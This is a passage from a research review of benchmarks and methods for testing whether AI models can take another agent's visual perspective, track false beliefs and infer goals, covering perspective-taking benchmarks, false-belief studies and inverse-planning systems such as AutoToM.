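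Early results on level 1 were poor as well. *The 3D-PC* (2024), by Drew Linsley and colleagues, tested people and deep neural networks on images of natural scenes. One task was to judge the depth order of objects, and another was to judge a line of sight, a basic form of perspective-taking. People were nearly perfect at the second task, while most networks were near chance. The networks had learned basic three-dimensional properties of scenes but could not use them to work out what was visible from another viewpoint.

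Góral and colleagues looked for the step at which models fail. Their benchmark, Isle-Brick-V2, has 144 scenes, each with one LEGO figure and one object, such as a dog or a chair. The scenes vary the object's position, whether the figure faces it, and the camera angle. Nothing blocks the view, so a figure facing the object can see it. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions about each scene in their own words, and partly correct answers earned partial credit.

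| Model | Which way is the figure facing? | Can it see the object? (level 1) | Where is the object from its point of view? (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 64.6% | 59.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 56.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 54.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on the level-1 question and, judging by the combined baseline that Góral and colleagues give, about 32% on the level-2 question. Only GPT-4o did much better than guessing on either question. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 38.9% at level 1, partly because it often responded that a toy figure cannot really see, despite an instruction in the question to assume that it could.

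All nine models were fairly good at locating the object relative to the figure, but most had trouble telling which way the figure faced. GPT-4 Turbo answered only east or south. It still chose east most of the time when Góral and colleagues zoomed in on the figure or wrote compass letters on the picture, and it gave the same answer for all eight photographs of a real person. Adding the correct heading to the prompt hardly improved the accuracy of the level-1 answers, so the models were also bad at using the heading when they had it.

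More recent models do better, at least in simple scenes. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, among others, on a version of the Director Task, in which a person across a table asks for objects and a partition may hide some of them from that person. The models mostly reported correctly which blocks the person could see, though they did not always act on this information. The task was made easier because the person always faced the models, so they did not have to work out which way the person was looking, and because the prompt explained that the person could see a block only when nothing stood in between.

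### Intentions without the other's view

If inferring a goal always required taking the other agent's perspective, models that are bad at perspective-taking should also be bad at inferring goals. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested both abilities in the same 37 models. Most were open models, many of them small. The only closed ones were GPT-4V Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

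IntentBench tests the understanding of intentions with 100 questions about pictures. Many of the pictures show ambiguous everyday scenes, and others are cartoons of the kind that developmental psychologists use to study how people understand actions. PerspectBench has 241 questions adapted from Piaget and Inhelder's three-mountains task. Groups of three or four cans replace the mountains, a doll faces them from some angle, and the model has to work out how the cans would look from the doll's position.

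Every model scored above chance (about 25%) on intentions, but none scored above chance (about 29%) on the doll's view. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on intentions but did worse than most of the other models on perspective. Larger models tended to do better on IntentBench, while size made almost no difference on PerspectBench. Across the 37 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

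The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. No model could do the perspective task, so the differences between their scores on it do not reflect differences in ability, and the intention scores had little to correlate with. The scores themselves are more informative, because they show that a model can answer questions like those in IntentBench at a nearly human level while failing completely to work out how a scene looks to someone else. These questions therefore do not require level-2 perspective-taking. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on learned associations between actions and their surroundings, which would be the familiar-pattern route to a goal. They also suggest that the gap is between abilities that need mental simulation and abilities that do not.

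Models may still fail to infer goals correctly when perspective matters. Gao and colleagues do not describe varying what the people in the pictures could see, so a model could probably have answered from its own view. PerspectBench does not test level 1 perspective-taking, which the apple scene requires. Together, these results show that high scores on intention questions are poor evidence of perspective-taking, but we still don't know how these models would have interpreted the screen.

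Gao and colleagues raise two objections themselves. IntentBench mostly shows real-life situations, which may resemble the models' training data, whereas PerspectBench shows sparse, laboratory-like arrangements. The models may also have had trouble seeing the cans. They reply that poor vision should have produced scores near chance, and the models scored significantly below it. They compare this to young children, who often choose their own view when asked for someone else's. This reasonably answers the objection about vision, but not the one about unfamiliar pictures. GPT-4o's results also suggest that the kind of test matters, since it failed PerspectBench but scored well above chance when Góral and colleagues asked it where a single object was from a figure's point of view.

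The comparison with people also needs some care. The human baseline came from 22 college students, and Gao and colleagues rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of them answered correctly, so human scores were high partly because of how the test was made.

A later benchmark, Omni-Perspective, avoids the difference in pictures by testing several abilities with the same photograph. Bingyang Wang and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind PerspectBench, describe it in *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* (2025). They tested 61 models on more than 2,200 questions. The results followed the order in which theory-of-mind abilities are thought to build on one another in people, except at level-2 perspective-taking. The weakness at level 2 therefore does not come only from comparing everyday scenes with laboratory ones.

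### A card seen from behind

A model that gets a three-mountains question wrong may have failed to account for the doll's different view, or it may have worked out that view incorrectly. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipSet, a benchmark designed to separate these possibilities. Each picture shows a card printed with a few characters, such as "81", and a toy monkey sitting on the other side of it. The model has to choose which of four options matches what the monkey sees. The benchmark has 28 items, each with its options in twelve different orders.

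Wang and colleagues ran the test on 103 publicly available models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. The named model families do not include GPT, Claude or Gemini. Mean accuracy was 8.96%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model scored 33.9%. Models scored so low because they usually chose the text exactly as the camera showed it.

| Kind of answer | Example when the card shows "81" | Share of all answers | Share of wrong answers |
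|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 8.96% | – |
| Egocentric | 81 | 75.88% | 83% |
| Similar-looking | 78 | 8.29% | 9% |
| Unrelated | 87 | 5.30% | 6% |
| No valid answer | – | 1.57% | 2% |

According to the abstract, egocentric answers made up roughly three-quarters of the errors, and the introduction gives the figure as 75.88%. In the results, however, 75.88% is a share of all answers, and the five categories add up to 100% only if it is read that way. Egocentric answers then make up about 83% of the errors, so the bias was somewhat stronger than the abstract suggests.

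The answer key is a bigger problem. It gives the text rotated 180 degrees in the plane of the card, which is what someone across a table would see if the card were lying flat. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would see no text if this were ordinary card printed on one side, or text mirrored from left to right if the card were transparent.

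The rotated and mirrored versions of "81" look much alike, but those of most letters don't. One item shows the letter "q", and the correct answer in the key is "b". One model in the study chose "p", with the explanation that the letter looks this way from the opposite side. Wang and colleagues counted this as an error, although a "q" seen from behind through a transparent card does look like a "p".

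Even if the answer key counted every similar-looking and unrelated answer as correct, mean accuracy would rise only to 22.55%, still below chance. The egocentric answers are harder to interpret. If the monkey is looking at the blank back of a card, none of the options is right, and a model that has to pick one might reasonably choose the text it can see. A version with the card flat on the table would remove this doubt, because the rotated text would then be the correct answer.

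Control tasks tested 24 of the models on the same pictures. The models scored 90.4% when they only had to recognise that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, 26.1% when they had to rotate the text without considering any viewer (barely better than guessing), and 10.3% on the full task. Scores on the rotation task correlated with scores on the full task (0.75), but scores on recognising that the views differed did not. Most of these models seem to have recognised that the monkey's view was different but could not work out what it saw.

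Wang and colleagues argue that the models also fail to combine the two abilities. They estimated each model's expected score on the full task by multiplying its scores on the two controls, and 22 of the 24 models scored lower than expected. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised the difference in views every time and rotated text correctly in 50.5% of cases, but scored only 33.9% on the full task. The answer key may account for part of this gap. It fits the rotation control, where models are told to rotate the text. In the full task, they have to work out from the scene how the text should change, and the scene as described does not require the rotation that the key treats as correct.

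Chen, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, found similar difficulties with no other agent in the scene. They gave 14 models, most of them open, a 360-degree picture that showed nearly everything in a room. The models then had to imagine, for example, standing at a cabinet facing a table, and name the nearest object behind them. The best model answered 26% of such questions correctly, compared with 18% for guessing. This suggests that much of the difficulty at level 2 is geometric and would remain even if a model fully understood that other people have their own views.

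It is unknown whether the same is true of the most recent closed models. A search in October 2026 found no published level-2 test of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or the closed models that other companies released in the second half of the year. The models that failed on PerspectBench and FlipSet were older or open, so it would be a mistake to assume that current models fail too.

### Supplying the missing view

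If models fail because they cannot transform a scene, one remedy is to have them draw the transformed scene before they answer. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with BAGEL, an open model that can both interpret and produce images. In the perspective-taking task, the model is shown a room with a red X on the floor. It has to answer, for instance, whether a chair would be on its left or right if it moved to the X and turned left. Other questions ask whether an object would be closer or further away.

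Bigverdi and colleagues generated the training scenes in a simulator, which could also render the true view from the X. They trained one version of BAGEL to generate an image of this view before answering. They compared it with versions trained on the answers alone, on written reasoning followed by the answer, and on a mixture of imagined views and plain answers. They tested each version in the same simulator and in a different one. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

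| Model | Same simulator | Different simulator |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL without this training | 40.3% | 62.7% |
| Trained on answers alone | 97.5% | 82.0% |
| Trained on written reasoning | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| Trained on imagined views | 96.8% | 87.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of views and answers | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 79.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 45.5% | 54.0% |
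| Gemini 3 Flash, no extra training | 55.0% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from practice at the task. In the simulator used for training, training on imagined views worked no better than training on answers alone. It did help in the new simulator, but only by five percentage points, or 15 questions out of 300. That advantage also varied with the resolution of the imagined images, and accuracy fell to 83.3% at the highest resolution. On a small outside test of 66 questions, the version trained on imagined views did slightly worse than the one trained on answers alone, although the mixture did better than both.

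When tested in the original simulator, the model scored 96.8% whether it produced an image first or answered straight away. Learning to draw other views may have improved how it represents space, but it didn't need a picture of the new view to answer. Written reasoning lowered accuracy in both simulators compared with training on answers alone. Bigverdi and colleagues think this is because changes of viewpoint are hard to put into words.

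In these questions, the model might move to the viewpoint itself, but no other agent occupies it. The X marks the position p and the question states the turn θ, so the model is given both. If there were a real person in the picture, the model would have to work out p and θ, and the models that Góral and colleagues tested were often wrong about θ.

Zhou and Kong did include another person in their task, in which the observer wears a camera and has to predict where the other person thinks the observer is. Gemini alone, answering directly from the recording, was right 34.4% of the time according to the paper's results, though the abstract gives a baseline of 42%. Zhou and Kong then split the task between two models. Gemini first reported where the other person was and which way they were facing. A second language model used this report to work out whether the observer was within the other person's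 field of view, then described the scene from that person's side. If the observer was outside that field of view, the second model considered what the person could have heard.

The two-step method raised accuracy to 50.7%. It helped most when neither person could see the other, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 47.7%. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the separate geometric step, because the method also added a second model. The first step remained a weak point, since Gemini identified the direction the other person was facing in only about 60% of cases. The second model had no pictures it could use to correct a wrong direction.

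## Working out what the other agent knows and believes

People form beliefs from what they see, what others tell them, and what they work out for themselves, and they keep those beliefs until something changes their minds. To work out what an agent believes when it acts, an observer therefore has to keep a record of what the agent learned earlier, as well as knowing what the agent can see at that moment.

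The observer can build this record one event at a time. For each event, it checks whether the agent witnessed it, heard about it from someone it trusts, or could have deduced it. If so, the observer updates the agent's belief. If not, it leaves the old belief in place, even when it knows that the belief is now wrong:

B(t) = update(B(t − 1), e) if the agent had access to event e

B(t) = B(t − 1) if it did not

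B(t − 1) is what the agent believed before the event and B(t) is what it believes afterwards. This is a simpler version of the belief revision in Baker and colleagues' 2017 model. It uses certainties instead of probabilities, but it covers testimony and deduction as well as sight.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives an example from ToMi, a collection of short stories that a program generates from templates. Liam, Jackson and Owen enter a front yard, where a radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The model has to predict where Liam will look for the radish.

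| Event | Where the radish is | Liam believes | Jackson believes | Owen believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three enter the yard | Not yet stated | – | – | – |
| The radish is in the crate | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate |
| Liam leaves | Crate | Crate | Crate | Crate |
| Owen moves the radish | Bottle | Crate | Bottle | Bottle |

Liam missed the last event, so his belief did not change and is now false. An observer that tracked only the radish's location would expect him to look in the bottle, which is the egocentric error in this task.

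Some questions concern what Jackson thinks Liam believes, which psychologists call a second-order belief. Jackson saw Liam leave before the move, so he should think Liam still expects the radish to be in the crate. If Liam had watched through a gap in the fence without Jackson noticing, Jackson would be wrong about what Liam believes. To answer such questions, the observer needs a separate entry for what each character thinks each of the others believes.

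The answer "crate" also depends on Liam learning nothing more before he looks.

| What happens next | How Liam could learn of the move | What he then believes |
|---|---|---|
| He returns, and both containers are closed and opaque | He has no way to | It is in the crate |
| He returns, and the bottle is clear glass | Sight | It is in the bottle |
| Jackson phones to tell him, and Liam believes it | Testimony | It is in the bottle |
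| He returns and finds the crate open and empty | Deduction | It is no longer in the crate |

Suppose Liam now walks straight to the crate. In the first case, he probably wants the radish. After Jackson's call, he probably wants something else, unless he doubts what Jackson told him.

### The dispute over false-belief tests

Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 with stories of this kind. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer later devised a second version, in which a container's contents don't match its label. For example, a child who has found sweets in a crayon box has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains.

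In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave a series of language models 40 tasks of these two types. A version of GPT-3 from May 2020 solved about 40% of them, and one from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to a six-year-old. He argued that either the models had acquired something like theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, or the tests do not measure theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls this conclusion controversial.

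Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed a detail in each so that the original answer no longer held. In the first story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while he is away. The last column below gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the original answer when completing a sentence about the character's belief.

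| Ullman's change | What the character should believe | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to think chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes told her it was popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in the box | 94% |
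| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | The cat is on the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | The cat is in the box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | 99% |

The changes involve what the character sees, is told and has previously done, and GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers for all of them. It seems to have matched the stories to a familiar type and given the usual answer.

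One of the prompts comes close to goal inference. Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating". The right answer depends on what she believes is in the bag, since that is what pleases her. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn", with a probability of 58%, but it had put 95% on her believing that the bag held chocolate. It is therefore unlikely to have inferred her taste from her belief. An accidental extra space in the prompt switched the answer back to chocolate.

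Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. He also rejects Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that we can accept that a test works for children and still doubt a machine that passes it, because we judge other minds partly by the process that probably produced their answers.

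Kosinski (2023) made the tasks much harder to pass in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a heavily revised version of the same study. Each task now had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to answer all sixteen prompts correctly, two for each of the eight stories. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and the last GPT-3 model each solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%.

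A task counts as solved only if the model gets every prompt right, so a model that got each prompt right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of the tasks. Some of the drop from the earlier scores therefore comes from this all-or-nothing marking, as well as from the new controls.

Two of the controls resemble Ullman's changes, and GPT-4 passed both in the popcorn story. When Sam looked inside the bag before reading the label, GPT-4 had her tell a friend about a bag of popcorn in 88.5% of completions. When a cousin told her what was in the bag, it did so in 99.6%. Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the original story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which describes a bag filled with popcorn, GPT-4 had Sam report popcorn 98.8% of the time. By the end of the story, when she had read the misleading label without looking inside, it had her report chocolate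 every time. Its answers followed what Sam had learned, as the update rule requires.

A story in which Sam looks inside the bag is easier than one in which the bag is transparent, because the text states that she looked, whereas with a transparent bag the model has to work out that she can see the popcorn. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT models did poorly on changes of Ullman's kind, although GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B performed at ceiling on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. But when they gave the altered stories to 757 people, the people also failed on half of the changes. Ullman had assumed that such changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, so this result weakens his argument that a model that fails them has none.

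Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models had stuck to a familiar script or had failed to consider what transparency implies. Research by Pi and colleagues supports the second explanation for many of the models' errors. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what the altered details implied, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. This is some evidence that the models can reason about beliefs, but an assistant that overlooks what transparency implies will still misjudge what someone knows, and therefore what she wants.

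A search in October 2026 found no results on Ullman's stories for models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how current models do on them. The stories and their answers have been public for more than three years, so a pass today would show less than one in 2023. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, call for a wider range of controls than Kosinski used, including controls for associative learning, as in research on animals.

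A model can also make the opposite mistake of assuming ignorance too readily. In one of Strachan and colleagues' stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's new curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Lisa's ignorance is not stated, so the reader has to infer it from the fact that a friend would not usually say such a thing on purpose. GPT-4 often replied that the story did not give enough information. When asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, it got every item right. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it was biased towards saying that characters did not know things. The right answer to the original question is always that the speaker did not know, so this bias did not lower its score.

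### Separating the perspective from the answer

If a model goes wrong because it answers from the whole story, one remedy is to remove the parts the character missed. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with two prompts. The first has the model identify which events in the story the character knows about. The second gives it only those events and the question. The method, SimToM, is named after the simulation account of mindreading.

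On ToMi's false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 81% and GPT-4's from 26% to 88%. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 must have been systematically choosing the wrong location without SimToM. On BigToM, which has more natural stories, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 41% to 71%. GPT-4 scored about 90% on BigToM with or without SimToM, but Gandhi and colleagues had used GPT-4 to create those stories.

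The gains were much smaller when Wilf and colleagues put both steps into one prompt instead of two. When people selected the events for the models, the models came close to solving the benchmarks. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in deciding what the character knows and keeping everything else out of the answer.

Chani Jung and colleagues' *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) scores perception and belief separately. They marked who perceived each event in ToMi and in FANToM, a set of conversations in which a speaker leaves and later rejoins, so they could test whether a model knew who had perceived what and whether it could turn that information into the right belief. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) write in *OmniToM* that models may identify what a character perceived and still struggle to infer what the character believes as a result. In terms of the update rule, models can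 check for access but often fail to update the belief. Jung and colleagues also developed PercepToM, a prompting method that has the model list who perceived each event and then uses that list to filter the story.

Jeon and Lee object to removing events because methods that do so usually require the model's output to follow a strict format, such as a list of sentences from the story. They argue that this makes models reason less well and remove the wrong things. In the radish story, GPT-3.5-Turbo reduced Liam's perspective to his entering and leaving the yard. It deleted the sentence about the radish being in the crate, although Liam knew this, and then answered "bottle". In a sample of 50 false-belief questions from ToMi, GPT-3.5-Turbo with SimToM treated something the character knew as unknown to them in 30% of cases, and treated something they didn't know as known in 18%.

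Jeon and Lee's own method, PICTURE, keeps the whole story. It prompts the model to explain in its own words which events the character does and does not know about, and to think step by step. For the radish story, the model explains that Liam does not know about the move. In the same sample of 50, the two error rates fell to 6% and 2%. Jeon and Lee had first tested the idea by inserting "Liam does not know that" or its equivalent before each event that a character had missed. This greatly improved answers about false beliefs without harming answers about true ones.

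The next table shows accuracy on false-belief questions in Jeon and Lee's own tests. In step-by-step prompting, the model reasons before it answers but receives no instruction about perspective.

| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ToMi | GPT-3.5-Turbo, FANToM | GPT-4o, ToMi | GPT-4o, FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 64.6% | 10.8% | 80.2% | 52.5% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 55.3% | 49.1% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
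| PercepToM | 79.7% | 25.3% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| SimToM | 81.0% | 27.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PICTURE | 83.5% | 58.1% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

PICTURE did best throughout, though it led SimToM by only two or three points on ToMi. The large differences were on FANToM's conversations, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored much lower with the two filtering methods than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. PICTURE also led with more recent small models, such as Qwen3-8B. But Agentic-ToM, a filtering method that takes more steps, beat PICTURE on FANToM with GPT-3.5-Turbo, by 64.5% to 58.1%.

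Jeon and Lee also let the model explain the character's perspective freely, then removed the events the character didn't know about before the model answered. Accuracy on FANToM fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. The model had reasoned without a strict format, so removing the events must itself have caused some of the drop.

They also varied the instruction about what the character knows, using GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi. Accuracy was 83.5% with the proper instruction, 76.7% with an instruction to ignore completely what the character thinks, and 57.8% when an irrelevant remark about the weather replaced the instruction. Much of the gain on these stories may come simply from drawing the model's attention to the character.

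These methods help less with questions about goals. On another benchmark, ToMBench, PICTURE raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 62.7% to 65.9% on questions about intentions and from 61.1% to 63.0% on questions about desires. Jeon and Lee suggest that few of those stories involve a false belief. If so, the model could usually answer correctly by interpreting the character's action using the facts of the story.

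### Broad tests in 2026

Researchers have since built much larger tests. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. Of the 22 models they tested, the Llama-2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. For the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy was between 90% and 100% on most items.

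The models did far worse on questions about what another person perceives. Their median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scenes were described in text, which suggests that the difficulty with other viewpoints discussed in the last section does not come only from reading pictures. Tong and colleagues also used the parable of the blind men and the elephant to write a task that tests whether a model can recognise that a person who uses only one sense may get a wrong idea of an object. Average accuracy on this task was around 50%.

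CogToM has no separate human score. Human annotators set the correct answers, so a model's accuracy measures its agreement with them. GPT-5.1 generated many of the items, and when its answers differed from the annotators', the team revised or discarded the item. This may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

In Bawatneh and colleagues' OmniToM, the model reads one of 895 stories and lists what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, so the test does not rely on a final answer. The model then labels a given list of beliefs, for instance as true or false, and as private to one character, shared by some or public to all. The first score below, F₁, combines the share of the model's listed beliefs that match the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found. The second is its accuracy in labelling who has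 access to the information, and the last is its accuracy on ordinary questions about the same stories.

| Model | Listing beliefs (F₁) | Labelling who has access | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 66.9% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Mistral Large | 53.5% | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 56.1% | 60.8% |
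| GPT-5 | – | 66.9% | – |

Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at assigning them to the right characters. They labelled the depth of a belief almost perfectly in most cases, but no model scored above 75% at identifying who had access to the information. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last on the ordinary questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly while also claiming that a character knew about something that had happened in their absence.

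The pattern in the scores is more reliable than their absolute values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but it scored an F₁ of only 72.9% on 21 stories that people had annotated by hand. GPT-5 judged whether two beliefs matched, so it has no score for listing beliefs. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. They report no human score on the full benchmark.

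*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people, using repeated games instead of stories. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participant plays the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapts to what the participant seems to expect, so doing well should require guessing the employer's next move. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human participants, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less. In a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to more sophisticated opponents better than people did.

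The other three models earned much more when a prompt had them predict the employer's choice before making their own. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance and earned about as much as people did. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned seven or eight points more per round. Something other than accurate beliefs about the opponent must have helped them. It may have been switching between options more often, since groups that switched more tended to earn more. A good score in such a game is therefore uncertain evidence that a model has worked out what its opponent believes.

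### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal activations contain information about what a character believes. They record the activations while the model reads stories, then train a simple classifier to recover the character's belief from them. The informative stories are those in which the belief is false. If the classifier can recover both that Liam expects the radish to be in the crate and that it is really in the bottle, the activations must contain information about his belief as well as the facts. Kosinski cites research that accurately decoded other people's beliefs from models' embeddings, the lists of numbers models use to represent text.

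Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so successful decoding does not establish that the model uses a character's belief to answer. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations that encode Liam's belief and see whether the model now answers that he will look in the bottle. Its answer about where the radish really is should stay the same, because otherwise the change may have altered the model's representation of the whole scene. Prompting experiments cannot replace this test. When Jeon and Lee say that a model "inhibits" what a character does not know, they mean only that it answers correctly when given the whole story, and they make no claim about its internal mechanism.

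## Inferring the goal by inverting the agent's planning

Once a program has estimated what an agent believes, it can use inverse planning to infer the agent's goal. For each candidate goal, it works out what a sensible agent with those beliefs would do and compares this with what the agent did.

MMToM-QA, a benchmark that Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published in 2024, has 600 questions about people looking for things in simulated apartments. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one about a man called Mark. He has opened the stove and all four kitchen cabinets, closed each without taking anything, and is about to open the microwave. He has not looked in the fridge. The observer knows that the microwave contains a salmon.

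Suppose the program is inferring what Mark wants. It starts with three candidate goals, chips, a salmon or an apple, and gives each a probability of one third. It then estimates what he believed at each moment. He opened the second cabinet, saw chips, and closed it again. If there was a 5% chance that he would leave behind something he wanted, and a 95% chance that he would leave behind something he did not want, the probability that he wants chips falls below 3%. To simplify the example, the program now drops chips and gives the other two goals a probability of 0.5 each.

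Mark has not seen inside the microwave, so the program considers several beliefs he might have about it. Say there is a 0.3 chance that he expects a salmon, a 0.1 chance that he expects an apple, and a 0.6 chance that he expects neither. For each pair of goal and belief, the program predicts a 0.9 chance that he will open the microwave if he expects to find what he wants there, and a 0.1 chance if he does not. When he opens it, the program updates the probability of each pair.

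| Mark wants | He thinks the microwave contains | Prior | Probability of opening it | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | Salmon | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| Salmon | Apple | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Salmon | Neither | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Apple | Salmon | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Apple | Apple | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Apple | Neither | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The rows for salmon add up to about 0.65, which is the program's probability that Mark wants salmon. An observer who assumed that Mark knew what was in the microwave would answer 0.9. If someone had secretly replaced the salmon with an apple, that observer's answer would drop to 0.1, but the program's would stay at 0.65 because Mark had not seen the swap. Once Mark opens the door, he can see what is inside, so the program updates the belief it attributes to him and repeats the inference with his next action. If he leaves the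 salmon where it is, he probably wants an apple.

### Too many pairs

This example has six pairs, but the full apartment has nine closed containers and twelve kinds of object. If Mark guessed one container for each kind, he could make 9¹² different sets of guesses, or about 282 billion. His beliefs also change as he searches. Zhang and colleagues' program divides his search into 23 steps, and even two possible beliefs at each step would give more than eight million possible histories. For each history, the program would have to work out what he would do under every goal.

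The program can reduce the work by sampling. It keeps a few hundred guesses, each pairing a goal with a belief. It discards the guesses that predict the agent's actions badly and copies those that predict them well. If it discards a correct guess too early, it can't recover that guess unless it adds new ones.

In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined sampling with online search in a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. They assume that the agent plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. Each guess contains a goal and part of a plan, which the program extends only when it needs to explain new actions. This saves computation and lets the program recognise a goal from a failed attempt, such as the careless agent's in Alanqary and colleagues' maze. The method allows for poor planning but not, by itself, for an agent who can't see everything.

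More recent systems use a language model to generate a few plausible goals and beliefs instead of searching through all of them. The language model can also replace the planner by directly estimating how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief. Any goal the model doesn't generate gets a probability of zero, even if it would explain the behaviour well. The model's estimates can also be poor when plans are long. On planning tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of steps grew, and only the 405-billion-parameter version stayed accurate.

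### How AutoToM builds its model

Earlier systems of this kind needed a hand-written model of the agent. Two of them, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume that every goal is to find an object and that every relevant belief is about where that object is. Zhang and colleagues designed AutoToM to choose the model automatically, with GPT-4o answering a series of narrow questions.

AutoToM first has GPT-4o identify the agent the question is about and extract the state of the world and the agent's actions or remarks at each step. AutoToM then proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might be enough to answer the question. These can include the agent's goal, its belief, what it observed, and what it thinks about other agents' minds. The possible combinations give 30 models for a single step. AutoToM starts with only the last step.

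GPT-4o next suggests a few values for each hidden variable, and AutoToM removes the unlikely ones, such as an observation the agent could hardly have made in that state. For those that remain, GPT-4o estimates each probability the model needs, such as how likely the action is given a belief and a goal. AutoToM combines these estimates with Bayes' rule and scores the model:

U = −H − 0.02n

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. n is the number of hidden variables, so the formula also penalises complicated models. If U is at least −0.693, AutoToM accepts the answer. Otherwise, it adds the variable that raises U most. If no variable raises U, it goes back one step in the story and tries again.

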